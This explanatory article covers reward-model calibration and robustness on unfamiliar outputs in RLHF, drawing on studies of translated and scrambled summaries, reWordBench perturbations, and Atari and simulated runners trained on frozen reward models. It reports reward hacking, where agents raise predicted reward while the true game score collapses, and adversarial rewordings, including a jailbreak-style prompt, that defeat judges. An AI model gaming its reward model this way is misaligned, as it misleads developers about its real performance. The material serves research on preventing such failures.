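# How reward models score unfamiliar outputs from early and exploring policies

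## What a reward model is, and which outputs are unfamiliar to it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. The system produces an output, the output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary, nobody can write down a rule that computes the right reward. Developers instead train a second system, the reward model, on examples that people or other AI systems have compared or rated, then use it to score whatever the first system produces. This technique shaped much of how chatbots respond, and researchers have also applied it to video games and simulated robots.

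A reward model's training data include only a sample of the possible outputs, and the system being trained soon produces others. Some are early, nearly random attempts. Others come from exploration, in which the system tries outputs other than those currently rated best, by chance or by design. The reward model may score these outputs too high, too low or about right, and training uses the score whether or not it is accurate.

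### The training loop

The system being trained is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over outputs, such as joystick moves, torques on a robot's joints, or the texts that could follow a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete output or episode sampled from the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, introduces the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the algorithm makes rewarded actions more probable, and the policy settles on heating the room only when it is cold.

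The thermostat's reward is exact. When the reward has to come from people's judgement, training takes three steps, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sets out formally. First, developers sample outputs from a starting model and collect human feedback on them. Second, they fit a reward model to that feedback. Third, they run a loop in which the policy samples outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards higher-scoring outputs. The next samples then come from a slightly different distribution. A reward model that stays fixed during this loop is called *frozen*.

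A language model that grades outputs (an LLM judge) also counts as a reward model if a policy is trained to get higher grades from it. A *verifier* only marks outputs correct or incorrect, usually against a reference answer. The *true reward* is the score the designers intend, which experimenters know only where a game score, a simulator or an answer key supplies it. A *false positive* is a bad output that the reward model or verifier scores as good, and a *false negative* is a good output that it scores as bad.

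### How comparisons become scores

Most human feedback on text consists of choices between two answers, because comparing takes less effort than grading on a scale. In a typical example from Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the annotator chose the second answer.

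The usual way of turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that an annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

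$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen answer leads by a point, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If it trails by a point, the loss is 1.31.

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add any amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$, and it cancels:

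$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition, and the added amount may vary from prompt to prompt. The data therefore don't determine a zero point for the scores or how scores compare across prompts. If a poem scores 4 and a proof scores 2, that doesn't mean the poem is better.

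The comparisons can also leave the scores of unfamiliar outputs undetermined. A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, this score is a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the text (4,096 of them in a model such as LLaMA 7B). Liu and colleagues point out that training then amounts to logistic regression on feature *differences*, so a pair of answers provides information about a feature's weight only if the answers differ in that feature. If no pair contrasts ordinary prose with strings of random characters, the data don't determine how the score should change between the two. The model still scores a random string, but the score depends on the network's earlier training and on weights set by other comparisons.

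*Coverage* is the extent to which the reward model's training data include the kinds of output the policy will produce. An *unfamiliar output* is one that is rare or absent in those data. A reward model may still score an unfamiliar output sensibly, because neural networks often generalise well, but its training comparisons don't guarantee that it will.

Collecting more comparisons of outputs from the same policy may not help. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), unlimited comparisons would give the best available approximation of human judgement only on that policy's outputs. Training changes the policy, and if the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, the best approximation for the old policy's outputs is generally not the best for the new policy's.

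### How scores move the policy

Maximising the average score alone would leave the policy free to move anywhere, and Casper and colleagues note that language models trained this way often end up producing nonsensical text. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model from which training started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

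The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its price. The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula shows what a scoring error costs. If a bad output scores one point too high, its probability relative to correctly scored outputs is $e^{1/\beta}$ times what it should be. That factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. An output with one chance in a billion under the reference policy can survive the larger factor and still be rare. One with a chance in a thousand can take over. So the penalty protects well against errors on text that the reference policy almost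 never produces, and much less against errors on text it produces now and then. (Real training runs stop short of this optimum, which softens the numbers.)

An algorithm also has to decide, sample by sample, which outputs to make more likely. A widespread rule comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the policy samples a group of $G$ outputs, 64 in that work, and each output's *group-relative advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

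$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the rule suits reward models trained on comparisons between outputs for the same question. Subtracting the mean removes $c(x)$, the amount that the comparison data doesn't determine.

The same rule applies when a verifier marks answers 0 or 1, the case that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out. If one answer in a group of four is correct, the marks 1, 0, 0, 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier also passes one of the wrong answers, the marks become 1, 1, 0, 0, and the false positive and the correct answer both get an advantage of 1.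 If the verifier instead rejects the only correct answer, all four marks are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in learned scores. Scores of 5.02, 5.00, 5.00 and 4.98 yield the same advantages as 7, 5, 5 and 3. If all four outputs are unfamiliar and the small gaps between their scores are only noise in the reward model, that noise affects the policy update as much as the larger gaps would.

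### Ranking, separation and calibration

The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better output gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the distance between scores also matters for training. The paper measures this with reward variance, the spread of scores over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. For gradient ascent on the penalised objective above, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound on training time is ten times larger. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore be slower to train on than a much less accurate one.

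The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on which policy produced the outputs. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's samples and nearly equal scores to another's. Benchmark results can mislead for a similar reason, because training applies the reward model only to *on-policy* outputs, those of the current policy, and these may differ greatly from the benchmark's.

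*Calibration* concerns probabilities. Through the Bradley-Terry formula each pair of scores implies a confidence, and a reward model is calibrated if that confidence agrees with how often it is right. Take 100 comparisons for which the predicted probability is 0.8. If the higher-scored answer is the better one in 80 of them, the model is calibrated there. If it is the better one in only 65, the model is overconfident by 15 points. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages such gaps. The evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by their probability and computes

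$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed accuracy in } B_m - \text{mean confidence in } B_m\,\big|.$$

If a second bin holds another 100 comparisons, predicted at 0.6, and 60 of them are correct, the ECE over this bin and the overconfident one is 7.5 points.

A reward model can be accurate or calibrated without being both. Multiplying all its scores by three keeps every ranking, and therefore its accuracy, the same, but a lead that used to imply a 0.73 probability of being preferred now implies 0.95. A model that assigns 0.5 to every comparison can't rank outputs, yet it is perfectly calibrated on a test set that includes each pair in both orders.

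Because ECE averages over all the pairs in a bin, it can also hide miscalibration on unfamiliar outputs. Suppose the bin at 0.8 holds 50 familiar pairs, of which the model gets 48 right, and 50 unfamiliar pairs, of which it gets 32 right. Accuracy over the whole bin is 80%, so the gap is zero, although the model is 16 points overconfident on the unfamiliar pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in weather forecasting, where a forecaster whose 30% chances of rain are too high in one season and too low in another can look calibrated over the year. To measure a reward model's calibration on unfamiliar outputs, evaluators have to bin those outputs separately, as experiments on scrambled and translated summaries have done.

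Some reward models give an uncertainty interval with each score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing such models, treats a prediction about which of two answers is better as confident when their intervals do not overlap, and it tracks the share of predictions that are both confident and wrong. These errors are the most worrying for training because a method that discounts uncertain scores will not discount them.

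### Four kinds of unfamiliar output

Outputs can be missing from a reward model's training data for different reasons, and the likely error differs with the reason.

The simplest kind of unfamiliar output is noise. An exercise in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints the output of a language model before any instruction training. The model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed formatting markers. The true reward of such text is low, but annotators have rarely compared it with anything, so the reward model has to generalise to give it a low score. For the policy to improve, the score also has to rise a little when the rambling gets slightly less bad.

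A near miss resembles a good output in almost every respect but fails in one that matters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reward models, includes prompts with precise constraints, such as answering without the letter "u". A fluent, helpful and otherwise correct reply fails if it contains a single "u". The reward model has to pick the one compliant reply out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The model with the highest overall result picked correctly in 98.4% of the tests for off-topic answers but in only 66.3% of those with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues found that calibration on this benchmark tracked accuracy closely overall, but least closely in mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a small error in these areas means complete failure, so confidence is a weaker guide to correctness. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent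 with near misses having all the features that normally accompany quality.

Some good outputs are unfamiliar because their form or method is new. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) cites move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, but it changed the course of the game. AlphaGo's reward was the result of the game, so the move was not penalized for being unfamiliar. A reward model fitted to experts' opinions of single moves might well have scored it too low, a false negative, and training would then have made the move rarer.

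The last kind exists because of a scoring error. Training favors high-scoring outputs, and an output can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If 64 equally good outputs are scored with independent, normally distributed, mean-zero errors with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring output will on average be overrated by about 2.3 points. Over thousands of updates, this selection leads the policy to outputs that no earlier policy produced and no annotator has compared. Leike and colleagues reproduce a case from Atari games in which an agent's score under a frozen reward model kept rising while its score in the actual game collapsed.

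The same text can belong to more than one of these kinds. Gibberish is noise when a raw model produces it by chance, and an exploit when training has led the model to produce it for its high score. This matters for measurement because a test on randomly scrambled text will miss errors that only a search would find. The score alone also can't distinguish an exploit from a brilliant new method, since both are strange outputs with high scores. Leike and colleagues call the problem difficult for this reason. They want a reward model to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, both to draw exploration towards good behaviour and to keep it away from bad.

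A reward model's false positives are also easier to correct than its false negatives. Casper and colleagues observe that features with overestimated rewards become more common in the policy's outputs, while those with underestimated rewards disappear. If developers keep collecting feedback from those outputs, they will see the overestimated features repeatedly and can correct their rewards, but they will have no examples of the underestimated ones to label.

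### When the early policy is the unfamiliar one

Whether early outputs are unfamiliar to a reward model depends on where its training data came from. A robot or game agent in standard reinforcement learning starts with random parameters, so its first rollouts are random movement. If the reward model learned from competent behaviour, these rollouts lie far outside its data when the policy most needs guidance. If its first comparisons came from random movement instead, its data covers the early policy well but doesn't include competent behaviour.

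A chat model starts from a pretrained language model that already writes fluently. Usually the same model, after some instruction training, also generates the samples for the reward model's comparisons, so those comparisons cover the policy's outputs best at the start of training and less well as the policy changes. As an example of this drift, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) cites the tendency of outputs to grow longer during training, away from the lengths in the preference data.

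Some chat models are exceptions. Developers sometimes use a publicly available reward model instead of training their own, and its training data may come from quite different systems. The chat policy may then produce outputs unfamiliar to the reward model from the first sample. Malik and colleagues found that results can degrade significantly when the reward model does not descend from the same base model as the policy, even if it ranks high on their benchmark. However, a different base model doesn't by itself make the policy's outputs unfamiliar, and the mismatch could do harm in other ways.

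## Scrambled and translated summaries: calibration as text moves away from the training data

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tests how a reward model handles unfamiliar text by taking pairs of outputs that people have already compared, altering them by a known amount, and scoring them again. The reward model is DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model that the open-source project OpenAssistant trained to score answers. In the test data, each prompt is a text, each response is a summary of it, and a person has picked the better of two summaries. The reward model's training data included the same collection, so the unaltered English pairs count as familiar. The paper defines the model's confidence as the larger of the two Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it is never below 50%.

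### Translation and random words

In the first experiment, translation software turned the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The two summaries in a pair were always in the same language. These are the averages over the three languages:

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
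| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

If the model is overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so adding the accuracy and ECE columns gives the mean confidence. This is about 87% on English pairs and about 86% on pairs with translated responses. Translating the responses therefore lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about one point. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by two points and confidence by more, to about 81%, so calibration improved.

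The second experiment varied the size of the change. A program went through the text and, with a set probability per word, inserted a random English word, deleted the word or replaced it. At 25%, "whether this relationship can be fixed" became "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". At 75%, almost no syntax was left. Each test ran ten times with different random changes.

Slight alterations to the responses reduced accuracy more than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident than on intact text. With heavier alterations, confidence dropped steeply until it matched accuracy. On heavily scrambled summaries the model was often wrong, but its probabilities were close to 50% and matched its success rate. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower on these summaries than on intact English.

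The translated summaries behaved like summaries with about 15% of their words changed. LeVine and colleagues conjecture that DeBERTa, because it was pretrained on many languages, represents a French sentence in nearly the same way as its English equivalent. The French summary would then be close to familiar text, and the reward model would score it confidently even though some of the detail that separates a good summary from a bad one has been lost.

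Changes to the prompt had much less effect. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than the authors expected. This suggests that the model ranks summaries largely by their own wording and makes little use of the source text. Such a model would be poor at penalising a fluent summary that misreports its source.

### What a policy can learn from calibrated guesses

A policy learns from differences between scores, so good calibration on scrambled text does not guarantee a useful training signal. A confidence of 55% corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, and one of 86% to a gap of 1.8. Razin and colleagues note that reward variance is half the mean squared gap between two outputs drawn from the policy. If typical gaps shrink from 1.8 to 0.2, the variance is 81 times smaller, and their lower bound on training time becomes about 4.3 times larger. Dividing rewards by their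 standard deviation restores the size of the updates, but at chance-level accuracy it only amplifies noise. With or without this step, the policy gets no useful direction from comparing one scrambled summary with another.

Slightly altered text poses a different risk because the gaps between the reward model's scores are wide, which makes updates large even when the ranking is wrong. The model misranks about one in three pairs of translated responses, so most updates still push the policy in the right direction. Scattered errors partly cancel, but errors that share a feature can do more damage if the policy can learn to produce that feature.

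An early policy, however, mostly needs the reward model to score less garbled text higher, which these accuracy figures do not measure. Both summaries in each pair had undergone the same treatment, whereas a policy's samples differ in how garbled they are. A reward model could do no better than chance at ranking two strings of random words and still score both far below a readable sentence, which would be enough to move a policy toward readable text.

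### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues also tested whether the scores themselves can reveal unfamiliar text. They borrowed the energy score, a measure from image classification, and applied it to the two responses in a pair:

$$S(x,y_1,y_2) = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

Higher energy suggests unfamiliar text. Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.3, while scores of −1 and −2 give 0.7. The scores in each pair are one point apart, so the confidence is 73% in both cases, but the energy differs because it depends on the overall level of the scores. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, not its internals or training data. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) attributes the method's wide use to this kind of simplicity.

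The detector reached an AUROC of 72.8% on translated responses. This is the probability that a randomly chosen translated pair has a higher energy than a randomly chosen English one, so guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was 63.1% for translated prompts and 77.1% when both were translated. Energy also detected scrambled text better than the model's confidence did.

For translated responses, the reported false-positive rate is 71.5% at a true-positive rate of 95%, which is far too high for a usable alarm. Papers differ on which class they call positive, so this means either that a threshold accepting 95% of English pairs also accepts 71.5% of translated ones, or that a threshold flagging 95% of translated pairs also flags 71.5% of English ones. Detection improved as the text became more scrambled, so it worked best where the model's confidence had already fallen and worst where the model was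 overconfident.

The formula has two further weaknesses for policy training. First, energy depends on the overall level of the scores, which comparison data do not determine, so unfamiliar text need not have high energy. Second, for a single output the formula reduces to the negative reward, $-r(x,y)$, so an exploit with a very high score would have very low energy and look extremely familiar.

Still, the detector's partial success is encouraging for early policies. Energy is high when scores are low, so an AUROC above 50% means this reward model tended to score altered responses below intact ones. The AUROC also rose with the rate of scrambling, which suggests that scores kept falling as the text got worse.

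### How far the result extends

The paper does not claim that random word changes resemble any real shift in text, and it notes that the human labels may not apply to heavily scrambled summaries. If two summaries are both nonsense, neither is better, and the correct confidence is 50%. Calibration may therefore recover partly because the labels have lost their meaning. The overconfidence on slightly altered text is better supported, since it also appeared under translation, which preserves most of the meaning.

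DeBERTa's ECE of 14.5% on familiar text is also high enough that scrambled text could easily have a lower one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 26.7% for a baseline model on the benchmark RewardBench, 10.6% for its own reward model and 5.2% for a version with further fine-tuning. *WildReward* (2026) reached 2.8% on another benchmark, RM-Bench, after using half the data to fit the two constants that convert score gaps into probabilities. The tests differ too much for a ranking, but they show that calibration on familiar text can be far better than DeBERTa's. None of these figures covers unfamiliar text separately. A model that is overconfident on slightly altered text and calibrated on heavily altered text would also be hard to correct with a single pair of constants.

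The largest gap in the evidence is that LeVine and colleagues tested one small model. *RewardUQ*, which compared methods for estimating the uncertainty of rewards, found that model size and the choice of starting model mattered most for accuracy and calibration. Later work has tested many more reward models on altered text, though mostly without measuring ECE.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to ten of the highest-ranked reward models of December 2024. The transformations preserve either the meaning or at least the correct ranking. Results for one of the models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, show how much the effect depends on the kind of change:

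| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of one word from prompt and responses | 91% | 89% |
| A wrong letter in 30% of words | 91% | 85% |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91% | 75% |
| Prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher | 91% | 60% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Comment "bad" on correct code, "good" on faulty code | 93% | 22% |

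Fluent paraphrases did more harm here than typing errors, so a reward model can misjudge text that looks normal to a reader. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The misleading comments pushed the model's accuracy below chance, to 22%. At that level its ranking is mostly reversed, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to write the faulty code.

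These results agree with LeVine and colleagues that altered responses reduce accuracy, but they contradict the idea that changes to prompts hardly matter. The cipher cut the accuracy of another model, GRM-Llama3-8B, from 92% to 19% without altering the responses. A prompt designed to make chatbots ignore their safety rules cut the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter judge from 91% to 8%. Translating a prompt or filling it with random words does not test for these failures. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found a related weakness in robot reward models. Some judge the same recorded movement differently when the instruction is reworded, even if they are accurate on average.

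The broadest evidence on confidence comes from *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested 26 reward models under ten kinds of change. It measured the probability each model gave to the response people preferred, before and after each change. On chat prompts, translating the responses lowered this probability significantly in 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so in 20. Changes to responses generally did more harm than noise in prompts, as with DeBERTa. Two of the four models that translation did not significantly affect have 27 billion parameters, but translation did significantly affect a 70-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The changes did much less harm on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

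This measure can't confirm the overconfidence, because the probability of the preferred response falls both when a model becomes suitably unsure and when it becomes confidently wrong. Zang and colleagues did link fragility to training results. They chose five robust and five fragile reward models and trained two policies with each, one on ordinary text and one on prompts and responses altered in the ways they had tested. The more fragile the reward model, the worse its second policy did against its first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Ten reward models are a small sample, and another language model judged the outputs, but the relationship is strong.

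*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested overconfidence in a more natural setting, using process reward models, which estimate after each step how likely a solution is to end in a correct answer. These models overestimated the chance of success, more so when weaker language models wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Of the text discussed here, solutions by weak models are the closest to the output of an early policy, and the error is in the same direction as on lightly scrambled summaries. Further training for calibration brought the average error close to zero.

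Wu and colleagues reduced the sensitivity to rewording by adding the penalty $\alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$ during training, which pushes the reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores. On ordinary chat prompts, the average loss of accuracy under transformation shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The penalty also helped with kinds of changes that were not used in training. When reward models trained with and without the penalty each picked the best of 64 samples, a language-model judge preferred the picks of the model trained with the penalty in up to 59% of cases. However, accuracy on unaltered chat text fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, and on safety prompts the penalty lowered accuracy even on transformed text.

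### Pairs of good answers

Text can also be unfamiliar because it is better than most of the training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), using reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. Those trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated on held-out data. But accuracy on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold fell as the threshold rose. The final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the first chat models, 70% from models that picked the best of several samples, and 67% from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

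Bai and colleagues give three reasons why accuracy declines among high-scoring answers. Differences between good answers are subtler, the training data contain few very good answers, and two high-scoring answers have similar scores. The last reason would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, where a gap of 2 points implies 88% accuracy and a gap of 0.5 implies 62%. So the decline doesn't by itself show overconfidence. Their evidence for overconfidence comes from a different test, in which they trained a policy on one reward model and scored its outputs with a second, trained on separate data. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the first gave higher scores than the second.

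Bai and colleagues also found confident errors on text from an unfamiliar source. In one pair that Anthropic researchers wrote by hand, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better answer admits ignorance, and the worse one gives a polished explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward models strongly favoured the polished one. They suggest this happened because the training data contained only text written by models.

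Text from weak policies was also unfamiliar to the reward model, because almost all of its training comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models. Training with the same reward model still improved policies more than fifty times smaller. Some of these small policies were unstable during training, and the authors think the mismatch was the likely cause.

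## Atari players and simulated runners: new agents trained on a finished reward model

In video games and physics simulators, experimenters can train a new policy from scratch on a finished reward model and check the result against the true reward. The new policy starts out clumsy and may improve by a different route than the first policy did, so it can behave in ways that the reward model's training comparisons never included.

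According to Leike and colleagues, one advantage of learning the reward separately is that developers can later reuse the reward model with a more capable agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) go further in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, arguing that if a reward model only works for the policy trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function.

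### Training both at once

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained the reward model and the policy together, on Atari games and simulated robots. While the policy practised, their system cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from its behaviour. A person chose the better clip, or in many runs a program chose the one with the higher true reward. The reward model kept refitting to these choices, and the policy kept training on its latest scores. The Bradley-Terry formula carries over to clips $A$ and $B$ by adding up the predicted rewards of their steps:

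$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} \hat r_t - \sum_{t \in B} \hat r_t\Big).$$

In Atari, the first 500 comparisons showed an untrained policy pressing buttons at random. The reward model trained on these before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk that meaningless scores would teach the policy irreversible bad habits. More labels followed at a falling rate, up to 5,500 in a full run, but the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 so that new labels had enough weight as the policy's behaviour changed. By the end of a full run, the training data therefore included none of the 500 comparisons of random play. The finished reward model had been fitted to the skilled policy's behaviour, and any accuracy on random play was left over from earlier training.

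Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start. The agents performed poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events forever. The researchers attribute this to the policy's behaviour moving away from the labelled clips, so that the reward model captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the missing part is probably the reward for scoring, because a random player loses almost every rally and early clips therefore contain many lost points and hardly any won ones.

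### Frozen reward models in nine Atari games

The Pong reward model lacked examples of competent play, but *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested reward models that had many. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert and then practised for 50 million steps, while the reward model received 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. In most experiments a program made the comparisons from the game score, so human error could not have caused the failures in those experiments.

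Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each of nine games, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though a fully trained reward model should make learning easier by giving informative scores from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues reproduce this Atari case.

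The reward models' fit to their labels did not reveal the problems with training new agents on them. The table compares each model's loss with the lowest loss the labels allow, which is above zero because some pairs are ties.

| Game | Average score with labels throughout | Reward model's loss | New agent on the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 1.5 to 2 times the minimum | Much worse |
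| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | Close to the minimum | Much worse |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | Close to the minimum | Much worse |
| Enduro | 1,200 | Over 4 times the minimum | No collapse |

Enduro is a racing game that awards points continuously, so nearly identical clips can differ by a point. The reward model could not distinguish such clips, which raised its loss, but it did recognise crashes and other important events. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are rare, so most pairs of clips are ties. A reward model can fit these ties well and still have little information about the few events that matter.

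Ibarz and colleagues trace the exploits partly to timing. Each label depends only on the total reward in a 25-step clip, so the comparisons don't determine exactly when the reward should come. In a hypothetical game that rewards picking up a key, the reward model might give the reward a few steps early, as the player approaches the key. The predicted and true totals would still agree in ordinary play, but an agent could collect the predicted reward repeatedly by stepping towards the key and back without ever picking it up. The actual exploits differed between games. The learned and true rewards generally agreed better over 1,000 steps than over 25, but that agreement was measured on the original agents' play.

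The original agents sometimes found such exploits too. Their game scores then dropped for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. But once an exploit became common, new labels lowered its predicted reward, and exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

### Better first runners, worse new ones

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make retraining fail. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for forward speed and loses a little for strong motor commands. They varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of labelling, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps, or 1 million to 8 million steps per run. Each run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons in total. A program supplied the labels, choosing between clips with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true reward.

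For each amount of practice the first agent got between labels, the researchers ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each of the ten frozen reward models. The new agents started from random parameters and used the same learning algorithm as the first agent. More practice produced better first agents, as expected, but the longer the first agent had practised between labels, the lower the new agents' true rewards were.

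The labelled clips are the likely cause. In an example run with 8 million steps, the first agent became skilled early, so most of its clips showed fast running. With 1 million steps, it improved slowly, and its clips ranged from poor to good movement. McKinney and colleagues suggest that training on clips of mostly fast running makes the reward model overfit to skilled running. The model may rank two fast gaits correctly but give poor guidance on a new agent's early twitches and stumbles, or on the transition from these to running.

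This explanation fits the data, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because extra practice changes the first agent as well as the clips. A direct test would add labelled clips of clumsy movement to the 8-million-step data, keep the number of labels fixed, and retrain. The new agents' predicted rewards would also help. Low ones would mean the agents probably got stuck for lack of guidance, while high ones would mean they had found something the reward model overrated, as the Atari agents did. McKinney and colleagues report only the true rewards, and they say the Atari failures may be a different phenomenon.

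### Spurious rewards in an unvisited room

A second experiment shows the overrating directly in a grid of 20 by 20 cells, split into two rooms by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons, a tenth of them from random movement. Because the first agent soon spent most of its time inside, the data contained little information about many of the outside cells.

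The reward model was a small neural network, and its output was largely arbitrary in poorly covered cells. Some of these cells received spurious rewards higher than any the first agent had encountered. To retrain, McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy directly for the frozen reward instead of having a new agent learn by trial and error. A failure here therefore can't be explained by poor guidance early in training. If the highest predicted reward is in the wrong room, the computed policy leads the agent there.

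With a single network, some new policies did substantially better than the first agent, but almost as many did substantially worse and got close to zero reward. McKinney and colleagues then trained five networks on different random resamples of the comparisons, put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. With the averaged outputs, all 20 new policies did at least as well as their first agents. The first agents' performance hardly changed, so the usual evaluation would have missed the improvement.

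Averaging works here because the five networks tend to assign mistakenly high rewards in different places. As a rough model, suppose that one network's errors in 200 unvisited cells are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The largest error will be about 2.7 points on average. If the errors are also independent across the five networks, the averaged error has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, which reduces the largest error to about 1.2 points. That may be too small to exceed the real reward inside.

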